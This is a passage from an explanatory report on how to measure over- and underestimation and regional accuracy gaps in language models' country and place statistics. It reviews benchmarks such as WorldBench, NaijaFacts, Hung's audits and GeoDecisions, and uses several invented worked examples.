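With p = 1, the formula gives nearly the absolute error when q is close to 0, and the absolute relative error when q = −1. Values of q in between count a given percentage error more heavily in a larger place. For the two incomes above, the rich country has the greater loss when q is above about −0.59, and the poor country does when q is below it. Coleman suggests finding p and q by asking an impartial decision-maker to rate combinations of error and true value, then fitting the formula to the ratings. If several plausible versions of the formula agree on which set of estimates is better, the exact choice does not matter.

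### The upward lean of percentage errors

The +25 percent in the first example is not peculiar to doubling and halving. If a model multiplies half the true values by k and divides the other half by k, its average percentage error is

½ × (k − 1) + ½ × (1/k − 1) = (k − 1)² / 2k

If a model's estimate is k times the true value for one country and 1/k times the true value for another, the average signed percentage error is 100 × ((k + 1/k)/2 − 1). This average is positive for every positive k other than 1, and comes to 0.45 percent for k = 1.1, 25 percent for k = 2 and 67 percent for k = 3. The two errors don't cancel because an estimate that cannot be negative is at most 100 percent too low, but can be any percentage too high.

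Percentage error is larger for an overestimate than for an underestimate by the same factor, which can make an accuracy gap look like a directional bias. Suppose a model's estimates are off by a factor of 2 in region A and 1.1 in region B, and are too high as often as too low in both. The average percentage error is +25% in region A and under +0.5% in region B, so a reader would conclude that the model exaggerates region A's statistics, even though the average logarithmic error is zero in both regions.

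The same floor has the opposite effect on absolute percentage error, which favors low answers. A model that answered zero for every country would have an average absolute percentage error of 100%, lower than the 200% for a model whose answers were all three times the true values.

Percentage and logarithmic errors are undefined when the true value is zero. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' predictions with the number of students completing academic programmes, which was zero in 209 of 608 cases. It therefore added 1 to both the estimate and the true value before taking the logarithm.

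Adding 1 to the estimate and the true value before taking logarithms works for counts of people, but it can distort comparisons between rich and poor countries on indicators with small values. Suppose emissions per person are 0.1 tonnes in a poor country and 10 tonnes in a rich one, and a model estimates twice the true value for both. The adjusted logarithmic error is 0.09 for the poor country and 0.65 for the rich one, although the ratio of estimate to true value is the same. Measuring emissions in kilograms would remove most of the difference.

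### Rank error

Indicators with different units can also be compared by rank. Manvi and colleagues sort places once by the model's ratings and once by the true values, give tied places the average of the positions they occupy, and rescale the positions from 0 to 1. A place's rank error is its position in the model's ordering minus its position in the true one. A positive value means the model ranks the place too high.

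The true and estimated rankings contain the same set of positions, and averaging tied positions does not change their total, so the rank errors over all places add up to zero. Rank error therefore cannot show a worldwide offset. For example, a model that overestimates electricity access by 5 points everywhere keeps the true order and has no rank errors.

For the same reason, if a model ranks one region too high on average, it must rank the rest of the world too low. This can make correct estimates look biased. In the following invented example, the model overestimates both countries in region A by 25 and gets both countries in region B right.

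| Country | True value | Estimate | True position | Model's position | Rank error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| A2 | 20 | 45 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| B1 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| B2 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The average rank error is +1.5 in region A and −1.5 in region B, so a map of rank errors would make both regions look misjudged, even though only one has wrong estimates.

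Rank errors also depend on how closely the true values are bunched. Suppose 100 of 200 countries have full electricity access. They share positions 101 to 200, so each gets the average position, 150.5. If the model answers 99.9 percent for one of them and 100 percent for the rest, that country drops to position 101. An error of 0.1 percentage points therefore moves it nearly 50 places. In a sparse part of the ranking, an error of 10 points might not change a country's position at all.

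### Direction of merit

Overestimating a country's income makes it look better off than it is, but overestimating its infant mortality makes it look worse off. The 11 indicators in *WorldBench* include both kinds. Higher values are better for electricity access and GDP per worker, and lower values are better for maternal mortality and unemployment. For others, such as population and the share of land used for farming, neither direction is obviously better. Moayeri and colleagues averaged absolute errors, so their results do not depend on these directions, but researchers measuring signed bias have to account for them before combining indicators.

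Suppose two models estimate income and infant mortality for the same poor region (invented figures):

| | Income | Infant mortality | Average of the errors | Average after aligning the signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | −10% | +10% | 0 | −10% |
| Model Y | +10% | +10% | +10% | 0 |

Model X makes the region look worse off on both indicators, yet its unaligned average is zero. Model Y makes the region look better off on one indicator and worse off on the other, yet its unaligned average suggests a consistent bias in one direction. Aligning the signs, here by multiplying the infant mortality errors by −1, makes each model's average measure how favourable its answers are.

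Manvi and colleagues align signs differently, by replacing infant mortality with infant survival when they compare it with models' ratings of people. This works for rank correlations because it only reverses the order, but it changes the size of percentage errors. If 40 of every 1,000 infants die and a model says 80, its error is +100 percent for mortality but about −4 percent for survival (920 instead of 960). The raw error is 40 per 1,000 either way. It is therefore safer to calculate the error before changing its sign, and to use percentage points for shares.

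Errors can still cancel after alignment. Model Y's aligned average is zero even though it makes two errors of 10 percent, and a model that exaggerates both a region's income and its infant mortality may mislead two different groups of users. A table of signed bias for each indicator avoids this problem. Even for one indicator, errors of equal size in opposite directions may not be equally harmful. Coleman's formula treats them as equal for simplicity, but he notes that for William Tell, an arrow an inch below the apple is much worse than one an inch above it.

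### Counting countries, people or questions

The simplest regional average counts every country equally, while another weights each country by its population. In a hypothetical region of six countries, one has 90 percent of the people and the other five have 2 percent each. A model underestimates electricity access by 4 points in the large country and overestimates it by 2 points in each of the others. On average, the model overestimates access by 1 point when countries count equally and underestimates it by 3.4 points when they are weighted by population.

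signed bias by country = (−4 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 6 = +1

signed bias by population = 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 2 = −3.4

Both results are correct. The first is the model's error for a typical country, and the second is its error for a typical person. When the statistic is a share of the population, the second is also the error in the regional rate that a user would get by averaging the model's figures for all six countries, weighted by population.

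Some tests use neither weighting, because the available questions determine how much each place counts. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests factual answers given as lists, 78 percent of the items concern North America, so that continent dominates the overall score. The models do worst on Africa and Asia, which have little effect on the score. The 2,000 places on Manvi and colleagues' maps balance densely populated areas against even coverage of the map, so an average over them weights neither countries nor people equally.

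Missing answers also change the weights, because a country drops out of the average when the model gives no number for it. In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) asked Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, for eight statistics on artificial intelligence in each of 213 countries and territories. The model gave a number in only 11.4 percent of its answers, and Hung did not check whether those numbers were right. Of the 30 places with the most refusals, ten were in Sub-Saharan Africa, more than in any other region.

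The size of the regions accounts for part of that result. The list includes 10 of Sub-Saharan Africa's 48 economies (21 percent), 8 of the 42 in Latin America and the Caribbean (19 percent), and 1 of the 3 in North America (Bermuda). With only eight questions per country, chance also has a large effect, and Angola appears both on this list and among the 20 countries for which the model most often gave a number.

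Regional boundaries can hide a bias too. Suppose a model overestimates an indicator by 10 points in the World Bank's three North American economies and underestimates it by 1 point in the 42 in Latin America and the Caribbean. If a study combines them as "the Americas", the signed bias will be about −0.3. Results for "Africa" can also depend on whether it includes Egypt and Morocco, which the World Bank groups with the Middle East. Someone who draws the boundaries after seeing the errors can make a bias appear or disappear, so the grouping should be fixed in advance.

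### A test in which Africa scored higher than Europe

Most tests find that language models are less accurate about Africa than about Europe, but Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, found that they were more accurate about Africa. The study covers 18 indicators, including AI publications, patents, laws and the computing power used to train models, for six years between 2010 and 2023. About 2,990 combinations of country, indicator and year had a reference value. Hung asked four open-weight models (which anyone can download) about each combination in three wordings, producing 35,880 responses.

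A response counted as correct if it was within 10 percent of the reference value. Of all responses, 27.4 percent were correct and 71.8 percent were wrong numbers. The models almost never refused. The correct share was 35.1 percent for Africa, 30.2 for the Americas, 28.1 for Asia, 24.4 for Europe and 23.5 for Oceania. All four models did better on the Global South than on the Global North. The difference was smallest for Llama 4 Maverick, which got 15.9 percent right for the South and 11.0 for the North, and largest for Mistral Large 3, which got 44.5 and 29.7.

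Hung does not conclude that the models know more about Africa, and offers two other explanations. One is that a proportional tolerance favours small values, which are more common in poorer countries. In his example, an answer of 40 publications passes when the truth is 44, but an answer of 12,000 fails when the truth is 15,000. The example does not support the explanation, because the first answer is 9 percent too low and the second 20 percent. If the percentage errors were equal, both answers would pass or both would fail.

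For whole numbers, a proportional tolerance is stricter when the value is small. With a 10% tolerance, if the true value is 4, the accepted range is 3.6 to 4.4, so only 4 passes. If the true value is 15,000, any answer from 13,500 to 16,500 passes. Small counts may still be easier to guess, because there are few plausible answers.

Hung's other explanation is that the available data differ by region. Reference values for training compute and model size exist almost only for a few rich countries, and only 1.8 percent of responses on these indicators were correct. But each model was asked 8,970 questions, and only 342 of them were about these indicators. They would have to make up nearly a third of the questions about Europe to lower a score of 35.1 percent to 24.4.

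Hung's regression also adjusts for question theme, year and model, and the odds of a wrong number were still about half as high for Africa as for Europe (odds ratio 0.52, 95 percent interval 0.38 to 0.71). Differences between themes therefore cannot fully explain the gap, though differences within themes could still contribute to it. The adoption theme, for example, combines a World Bank index of digital government in 198 countries with a survey of businesses in 34.

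Zeros in the data are another possible cause of apparent bias. One indicator, from Stanford University's annual AI Index, is the number of AI-related laws that each of 124 countries passed in 2023. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), only 15 countries passed any, of which 11 were in Europe (counting Russia) and none were in Africa. A model that always answered zero would be right about every African country in the data and wrong about those 11 European ones.

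The paper does not explain how it scores answers when the true value is zero, where percentage error is undefined. Its results suggest that an answer of exactly zero counted as correct. The regulation theme consists of the laws indicator and a yes/no indicator for whether a country had published a national AI strategy, with at most 70 observations. If every answer had counted as wrong where the true value on the laws indicator was zero, no model could have scored above about 44 percent on the theme, but Mistral Large 3 scored 54.2 percent and Qwen3 scored 53.6 percent.

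Adjusting for theme does not remove this advantage, because the regression assumes that a theme is equally easy in every region. The effect could be considerable if many of the African questions have zero as the answer. In a hypothetical case where a tenth of them do and the model gets all of those right, a score of 28 percent on the rest would rise to 35 percent overall. The actual share of zeros in Africa is probably below a tenth for laws alone, but counts of AI mentions in legislatures add more zeros. Stanford HAI found no mentions in 32 of the 80 countries it examined for 2023.

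The yes/no indicator probably contributes less, since it covers only 35 countries. A 10 percent tolerance is meaningless for it, and a guess has a good chance of being right. Hung notes that such questions are easier than those that ask for a quantity. Separate results for zeros, yes/no values and other numbers would show how much of Africa's lead remains.

A pass/fail rule cannot reveal a directional bias because it discards the sign of the error. If the truth is 100, answers of 50 and 200 both fail. Africa's higher score is therefore compatible with overestimates, underestimates or a mixture among the roughly 65 percent of responses that were not correct. The rule also discards the size of the error, so the comparison between regions depends on the tolerance. Suppose a model's estimates are 12 percent too low for every country in region A, but exactly right for half the countries in region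 B and five times too high for the other half. Raising the tolerance from 10 to 15 percent would raise region A's score from 0 to 100 and leave region B's at 50.

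## Unequal accuracy between regions

An accuracy gap is the difference in mean absolute error (MAE), or in mean absolute relative error, between regions or income groups. It can exist without signed bias. In an invented example, a model's estimates of electricity access are off by +2, −2, +2 and −2 points in region A and by +10, −10, +10 and −10 points in region B. The signed bias is zero in both regions, but the MAE is 2 in region A and 10 in region B, so the accuracy gap is 8 points. Signed bias can also differ between regions without an accuracy gap, as it did for Model 1 in the earlier example of three models, which had opposite biases in its two regions.

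*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested how well GPT-5 and three other models estimate different societies' ratings of everyday norms, using 150 scenarios. After the researchers subtracted each society's signed bias, GPT-5's mean absolute error still ranged from 0.60 to 1.34 scale points between societies. For all four models, the remaining error tended to be larger in less developed societies. Across 85 societies, its correlation with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, was between −0.52 and −0.77. The researchers advise caution in interpreting this link, and estimating ratings of norms is a different task from recalling official statistics.

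### How WorldBench measured the gap

The most detailed study of accuracy gaps on ordinary country statistics is now dated. *WorldBench* (Moayeri et al.), presented in June 2024, tested 20 models released in 2023. Fifteen were open models with 2.7 to 14 billion parameters, such as Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen. The other five were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and two versions of a Cohere model, one of which could search the internet.

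Each model answered 2,225 questions about 11 World Bank indicators, which had reference values for 202 countries on average. The indicators also included carbon dioxide emissions per person, renewable energy, education spending and the share of women in parliament. Each reference value was an average of the figures available for the past three years, so that as many countries as possible could be included. Single-year values differed from these averages by 5.6 percent on average, so even a very good model could not be expected to have zero error.

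The prompt asked for a number only and gave one worked example, with Swiss figures. A program then extracted the number from each reply, allowing for words such as "million". It found one in 88.9 percent of about 44,500 replies. Moayeri and colleagues checked three samples by hand:

- Of 450 replies from which the program extracted nothing, 85.2 percent contained no usable answer.
- Of 945 replies with an extracted number, the program had read 98.7 percent correctly.
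- Of 825 replies with very large errors, it had read 93.7 percent correctly, so a few of the largest errors were reading mistakes.

The averages exclude replies without a number. If the models declined to give a number more often for countries they had little information about, the published gap is too small. The pattern of refusals in Hung's audit of Llama 3 8B, described earlier, only weakly supports this.

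### Results by region, income and country

The absolute symmetric relative error, averaged over all models and indicators, was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. For a single country, an error of 0.316 means the estimate is either 46 percent too high or 32 percent too low, and an error of 0.461 means it is either 86 percent too high or 46 percent too low. The average error also rose with each lower income group, from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income countries.

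Errors varied even more between individual countries, and were nearly three times as high for some as for others. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and 13 of them were European, while the 15 with the highest errors were all low-income.

High-income countries had the lowest error in 19 of the 20 models, and low-income countries had the highest in 18, so the pattern did not come from a few poor models. Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest error of any region in 15 models. Emissions, renewable energy and unemployment contributed most to the gaps.

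The gap between regions was even larger in median error than in mean error. With GPT-4 left out to save money, the median error was 0.19 for North America and 0.46 for Sub-Saharan Africa, about 2.4 times as high. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference between medians and means to outliers in the rich regions, such as Greenland and Bermuda, which is one of North America's three economies.

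### Worst group minus best group

To compare models, Moayeri and colleagues calculated a "disparity", the average error of the worst group minus that of the best. For the regional averages above, the disparity is 0.461 − 0.316 = 0.145. Every model had a disparity of at least 0.1 between regions, and 16 of the 20 did between income groups.

Some disparity would appear even if geography made no difference, because group averages would still differ by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that countries' errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. Sorting 202 countries at random into seven equal groups would then give an expected disparity of about 0.05, and sorting them into four would give about 0.03. The expected disparity is larger with seven groups because each average covers fewer countries and there are more averages from which to pick the extremes.

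The researchers therefore sorted the countries at random into seven groups and into four, ten times each, and used the average disparity as a baseline. Nearly all the real disparities were far above it. This supports the main finding, though the baseline may be too low for regions. If the seven random groups were similar in size, each contained about 30 countries, and an average over 30 countries varies much less than an average over North America's three. Shuffling the existing region labels among the countries would have kept the real group sizes. Ten trials are also too few to estimate how often chance would produce a disparity as large as the real one.

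### The effect of the example country

Moayeri and colleagues also found that the size of the gap depended on the prompt. They repeated the test on the 15 open models, using figures from Colombia or Mali as the worked example. The table gives the mean errors, and the two disparities are calculated from them. At the time, Afghanistan and Pakistan counted as part of South Asia.

| Group | Swiss example | Colombian example | Malian example |
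|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.346 | 0.356 | 0.379 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.361 | 0.362 | 0.389 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.420 | 0.395 | 0.429 |
| South Asia | 0.468 | 0.431 | 0.443 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.463 | 0.451 | 0.482 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 0.472 | 0.446 | 0.472 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.466 |
| **Disparity between regions** | 0.169 | 0.129 | 0.103 |
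| High income | 0.382 | 0.388 | 0.412 |
| Low income | 0.537 | 0.517 | 0.479 |
| **Disparity between income groups** | 0.155 | 0.129 | 0.067 |

With the Malian example, the disparity between income groups fell by more than half, although the researchers describe the reduction as slight. Sub-Saharan Africa was also no longer the region with the highest errors. Errors rose for rich countries and fell for poor ones, which would be expected if the example figure shifted the models' answers towards it. In that case, part of the gap measured with the Swiss example came from the prompt. The prompt does not explain the whole gap, because rich countries still had the lowest errors with all three examples.

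### Which countries had the largest errors

Moayeri and colleagues correlated countries' errors with each of the 11 indicators. Errors were only weakly related to a country's size, with correlations of −0.14 for population and −0.19 for total GDP. The three strongest correlations were −0.40 for GDP per worker, 0.38 for maternal mortality and −0.35 for electricity access. These are moderate correlations, and all three point to larger errors in poorer countries.

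These correlations look weak compared with the lists of best and worst countries, which split perfectly by income. The method of calculation probably explains much of the difference. The researchers computed a separate correlation for each combination of model and indicator, then averaged the results. A model's error on one statistic for one country is partly random, which weakens each correlation. The country lists average over 20 models and 11 indicators first, so most of the random error cancels out.

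The researchers also asked each question five times to see whether less consistent answers had larger errors. This was the case for population (a correlation of 0.75) and electricity access (0.65), but the correlation was only between 0.3 and 0.4 for most other indicators and about zero for GDP per worker.

The published results don't show whether the models over- or underestimated any country's statistics, because the researchers averaged the errors without their signs. A reanalysis of the models' answers would only need to keep the signs to show this.

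### NaijaFacts, a test of current models

No one appears to have published a rerun of *WorldBench* on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest current test is *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026). Native speakers of Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions, mostly about demographic and health statistics. *NaijaFacts* tested eight models on these questions for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, adapting them where necessary. Claude Opus 5, one of the eight models, marked all the answers right or wrong, accepting small differences in rounding.

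In English, the models answered 20 percent of the questions correctly for Nigeria, 49 percent for the United Kingdom and 50 percent for the United States. The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66 and 79 percent on the two rich countries but only 28 or 29 percent on Nigeria. There is far more online text about the United States than about the United Kingdom, yet their scores were nearly equal, which suggests that the amount of text about a country does not fully explain the differences in accuracy.

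The Nigerian score would be even lower without eleven easy items about the statistical system, such as what the abbreviation TFR (total fertility rate) stands for. Across all five languages tested, the models got 59.8 percent of these right, compared with 8.6 percent of the items from Nigeria's 2024 Demographic and Health Survey.

The test may also exaggerate the gap. That one survey supplies 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, so a model that had not learned its results would get most of the Nigerian questions wrong, even if it knew figures from an earlier survey. Also, eight British and nine American answers come from an international database on water and sanitation. Access to both is close to 100 percent in these countries, so many of these answers are easy to guess. Such guesses could account for at most nine of the 30 points between Nigeria and the United States.

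A larger question set covers all 54 African countries and takes its figures from the World Bank and the Demographic and Health Surveys. Claude Opus 5, the only model tested on it, answered 26 percent of 5,358 statistical questions correctly, so its low Nigerian score does not depend on a single report. It scored 98 percent on African politics and 96 percent on African culture. Because the set covers only African countries, it does not measure a gap between continents.

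Within Africa, poorer countries did not consistently score lower. Burundi, one of the poorest countries, scored 45.6 percent across all three subjects, while the much richer Seychelles scored 29.4 percent. With about 120 questions per country, each score has a margin of error of roughly nine points, so small differences could be due to chance.

### Other recent evidence

Powdthavee and Geiger's climate survey test, described earlier, is the other recent study with numerical estimates for many countries. The four models it tested, released in 2024 and 2025, all made larger absolute errors for countries with lower income and internet use. Hung's benchmark of open-weight models is the exception, with higher scores for Africa than for Europe.

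Hung also used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying components behind many scores, on the scores of 177 countries across 18 indicators. It took 15 components to account for 90 percent of the variation, and the largest ones contrasted themes such as regulation and safety. A strong divide between North and South should have appeared as one dominant component. Hung concludes that accuracy for a country depends more on the indicators chosen than on geography. However, random variation in the scores would also spread over many components, so a moderate geographic gap could still be present.

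The following studies are neighbouring evidence, because they test something other than national statistics:

- **Events.** Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025), in *TiEBe*, asked nine models about notable events in 22 countries. Twelve countries scored at least 20 percentage points below the United States, and the largest difference was 41 points. For events before 2023, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and a country's total GDP was 0.73.
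- **Lists of facts.** *ListQA* tested 34 models from eight families on questions such as which stadiums opened in California in a given period. Africa and Asia had the lowest scores in every family and at every model size. South America was among the best, so the pattern is not simply one of rich and poor continents.
- **Locations and distances.** *MultiGlobeQA* (2026) tested geospatial reasoning. Without outside information, eight of nine models were more accurate on high-income than on low-income regions, but by no more than 5.8 points.
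- **Survey answers.** Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, had nine older open models simulate answers to the World Values Survey in 59 countries. Most models were more accurate for countries with higher GDP per person. Egypt, Jordan and Iraq were among the countries with low accuracy.

### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

The accuracy gap between regions cannot be larger than the worst region's error, so it must close if a model becomes accurate everywhere. Until then, whether the gap is narrowing can depend on how it is measured. For example, if a new model reduces the average error from 0.60 to 0.20 in region A and from 0.40 to 0.10 in region B (invented figures), the difference between the regions halves from 0.20 to 0.10, but the ratio of region A's error to region B's rises from 1.5 to 2.

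When a test counts correct answers, a very weak model has a small gap between regions because it gets nearly everything wrong. Afolabi and colleagues saw this effect when they asked their questions in Yorùbá instead of English. The models' average score fell from 50 to 27 percent for the United States and from 20 to 11 percent for Nigeria, which narrowed the gap from 30 points to 16.

Their published averages also imply that stronger models had wider gaps. The three strongest scored at least 37 points lower on Nigeria than on the United States, while the other five scored at most 26 points lower. But both groups gave between two and three times as many correct answers for the United States as for Nigeria. Stronger models had therefore improved on both countries by roughly the same factor, which added many more points to the United States score because it was higher.

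Other studies give mixed results on whether more accurate models are also more even across regions. In *WorldBench*, the best model had an average error of 0.19, about half the typical figure, but its disparity between regions was still at least 0.1. In the climate survey test, the least accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the strongest link between error and national income. Jian and colleagues found that the model with the highest average accuracy, GLM-4-9B, was less even across countries than ChatGLM3-6B, an earlier and less accurate model from the same family. The standard deviation between countries was 4.9 percent of the average score for GLM-4-9B and 2.9 percent for ChatGLM3-6B.

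Supplying the facts did not remove the gap in *MultiGlobeQA* either. When the prompt contained the correct information, all nine models were 2.3 to 9.0 points more accurate on high-income than on low-income regions. For every open-weight model, the gap was wider than without the information. The median supplied text was 1.4 times as long for high-income regions, which may have contributed.

No published study has yet measured how large current models' errors are by region on ordinary indicators such as income, electricity access or infant mortality. *NaijaFacts* and Hung's benchmark have only pass/fail scores, so a model could have become much more accurate about Nigerian fertility without its score changing.

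## Where models overestimate and underestimate

Models' absolute errors are larger for poorer countries, but this does not show whether their figures are too high or too low. Few studies report the direction of error, and the most detailed of these tested models on points on a map rather than whole countries. Results for points do not carry over to countries, because a model can misjudge population density at many places in India and still give the country's total population correctly.

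### Ratings of 2,000 places by models from 2023

The main evidence comes from the 2024 paper by Manvi and colleagues. Five models from 2023 rated 2,000 populated places zero-shot for six indicators, on the scale from 0.0 to 9.9. The reference values came from detailed maps of infant mortality, population, buildings, night lights and climate. The table gives the Spearman correlation between ratings and reference values. The last two rows use the expected value of the first digit instead of the written rating.

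| Model | Infant mortality | Population density | Built-up area | Night lights | Temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
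| GPT-4 Turbo, expected value | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, expected value | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest value, 0.89, but its written temperature ratings reached only 0.70. Those ratings were on average just 0.43 points from their mean, so many places probably tied, and the expected value separated them.

Correlations of this size still leave room for large errors. If no places tie, the typical rank error follows from the Spearman correlation ρ, with ranks scaled from 0 to 1:

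root mean square rank error ≈ √[(1 − ρ) / 6]

For GPT-4 Turbo's written ratings of population density, ρ = 0.76 implies a root-mean-square rank error of about 400 positions out of 2,000. Even ρ = 0.89 implies an error of about 270 positions. The errors within a region can also all be in the same direction. If a model ranked all 300 places in a hypothetical region 400 positions too low, and its only other error was the small upward shift this forces on the remaining 1,700, the correlation would still be about 0.96.

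### Maps of mean rank error

Manvi and colleagues calculated each model's rank error for each place, then averaged the errors across models. On their maps, points are red where the models ranked a place too high on average, blue where they ranked it too low, and almost white where the average error is near zero.

Averaging errors across models helps reveal the biases they share, but errors in opposite directions cancel, so white points are ambiguous. If five models had rank errors of +0.3, −0.3, +0.2, −0.2 and 0 at one place (invented figures), the point would be white even though four of the models misplaced it by 400 to 600 positions. The paper treats the many white points as places that the models ranked correctly, but the averages alone cannot establish this.

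The paper has maps for three of the six indicators, and each has a regional pattern:

- **Population density:** the models ranked places in Africa and India too low.
- **Built-up area:** they ranked less developed regions too high.
- **Infant mortality:** they ranked areas such as South and South-East Asia too low.

Manvi and colleagues call these errors systemic, "though not severe". They give no regional averages or intervals, so readers have to judge the severity from the colours. For night lights, temperature and rainfall, they report correlations but not whether the models' estimates were too high or too low.

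These errors do not consistently make poor regions look worse off. The models underestimate infant mortality in South Asia, which makes the region look healthier than it is, and overestimate built-up area in less developed regions, which makes them look more urban. By contrast, the same models rated residents' character less favourably in poorer places. A general impression of Africa as empty land does not explain the results, because it should have lowered the ratings for built-up area as well as for population density. Shrinkage may account for part of the pattern, since a place near the top of the true ranking has little room to move except downwards.

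### Ratings and recalled figures

Manvi and colleagues add that the same models can state the populations of these areas when asked. They conclude that the models lack "a more intuitive understanding" of population density there. They do not report testing the accuracy of the recalled populations.

Many web pages repeat a country's population total, but to rate density, the model has to estimate how many people live around one point and compare that with every other populated place on Earth. A model could have learned India's total and still not use it in the rating. A shift or stretch of the scale that applied equally to all places would leave their order unchanged, so misunderstanding the scale would not be enough to produce the bias. Something about the region itself must have affected the ratings.

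A direct test would be to ask the models for people per square kilometre at the same 2,000 places, rank the answers, and compare that ranking with the one from the ratings. If only the ratings ranked places in Africa and India too low, the bias would come from how the models turn knowledge into a score. If the density answers also ranked them too low, the bias would come from the models' knowledge of local density, even if they recalled national totals well.

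Whether a model's recalled figure or its rating matters depends on the use. Someone who asks for the population of India needs the recalled figure. A charity that has a model rate thousands of sites by how many people live nearby would get biased ratings, and could overlook crowded places in Africa and India.

Accurate recall of populations is also weak evidence that a model is accurate on other statistics. In the test by Afolabi and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 got most statistical questions about African countries wrong, so for those questions there was no correct recalled figure to compare with a biased rating.

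### GeoDecisions, a rerun from November 2026

In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer systems. Their benchmark, GeoDecisions, uses the same 2,000 places and six indicators, and adds a separate image classification task. They tested six decision models, which assign a probability to each possible answer instead of writing text. Here the possible answers were the 100 ratings from 0.0 to 9.9, and the expected value was the estimate. Four of the models have public weights (pplx-decider-v1.2, GLiDE-27B, KnowLine-31B-Gen1 and Sieve-31B-v3), and two are closed (GPT-6 Luna and Jev-1.14).

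Each model received the coordinates alone, the address alone, or the full prompt with coordinates, address and nearby places. The table compares the highest correlations from the 2024 paper with the ranges for the six decision models.

| Indicator | Highest in the 2024 paper | Decision models, full prompt | Decision models, coordinates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant mortality | 0.85 | 0.71 to 0.93 | 0.69 to 0.84 |
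| Population density | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.34 to 0.70 |
| Built-up area | 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.78 | 0.24 to 0.67 |
| Night lights | 0.82 | 0.80 to 0.88 | 0.23 to 0.70 |
| Temperature | 0.89 | 0.90 to 0.97 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Rainfall | 0.84 | 0.89 to 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.75 |

Estimates of temperature and rainfall clearly improved. The best new model did no better than GPT-4 Turbo on population density and built-up area, two of the indicators with regional errors in 2024. Small differences mean little here because Wongso and colleagues recalculated the reference values.

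Place names mattered most for population density, built-up area and night lights, which can change within a few kilometres. From coordinates alone, GPT-6 Luna reached correlations of about 0.7 on all three, while no other decision model exceeded 0.40. But more information did not always help GPT-6 Luna, whose correlation for infant mortality was 0.71 with coordinates and 0.59 with the address.

The results are also relevant to ordinary language models. The four open decision models derive from Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and with the full prompt each came within 0.08 of its base model on every indicator.

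For these six indicators, Wongso and colleagues report only correlations, with no map of rank errors and no over- or underestimates by region. It is therefore unknown whether newer models still rank population density in Africa and India too low, and a correlation of 0.83 is compatible with that error. The predictions are public, so anyone could calculate the rank errors.

Their account of the reference data raises doubts about the older maps. The code from GeoLLM, the 2023 study that introduced the prompt, added up all non-negative pixels in a window around each place. Near a coast, where part of the window is sea, this made rates and shares too small. If the 2024 paper used the same procedure, correct ratings of coastal places would have appeared as overestimates.

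The size of the area each reference value covers also matters. Manvi and colleagues describe areas of 25 square kilometres, but Wongso and colleagues, who reproduced GeoLLM's extraction, describe a window about 25 kilometres across, or about 625 square kilometres. The prompt names an address and nearby places, so a model may rate a small town while the reference value also covers the surrounding farmland. This mismatch could explain some of the apparent overestimates of built-up area in less developed regions, where such towns are common.

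### July temperatures at 15,395 points

*Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest published measurement of signed errors. The researchers asked each model ten times for the mean July air temperature from 1991 to 2020 at each of the 15,395 land points on a one-degree grid. They averaged the answers for each point and subtracted the value from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. Because the answers were in degrees Celsius, the errors show a worldwide offset, which ranks cannot show.

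Most models had an RMSE of 3 to 6 °C and a signed bias within about 1 °C of zero. GPT-5 had the lowest RMSE, 3.49 °C, and a bias of +0.88 °C. A 70-billion-parameter model specialised in climate texts had the highest RMSE, 10.20 °C, and a bias of +3.93 °C.

The maps of signed error differ between models:

- **GPT-5** was too cold in Central Asia and parts of South America, and too warm in Greenland and parts of the Sahara.
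- **GPT-OSS 120B**, an open model from OpenAI, had a similar regional pattern, but with the opposite sign in some areas.
- **Mistral Small 3.1 and Gemma 27B** were too warm across much of the northern mid-latitudes and too cold in parts of the Southern Hemisphere.

Altitude had a more consistent effect. The table gives the signed bias in °C.

| Altitude in metres | Share of points | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS 120B | Mistral Small 3.1 | Gemma 27B |
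|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500 | 60.5% | −0.14 | −1.39 | −0.02 | +0.23 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 19.2% | +0.61 | −0.34 | +0.84 | +1.11 |
| 1,000 to 1,500 | 10.3% | +1.50 | +0.21 | +1.88 | +2.01 |
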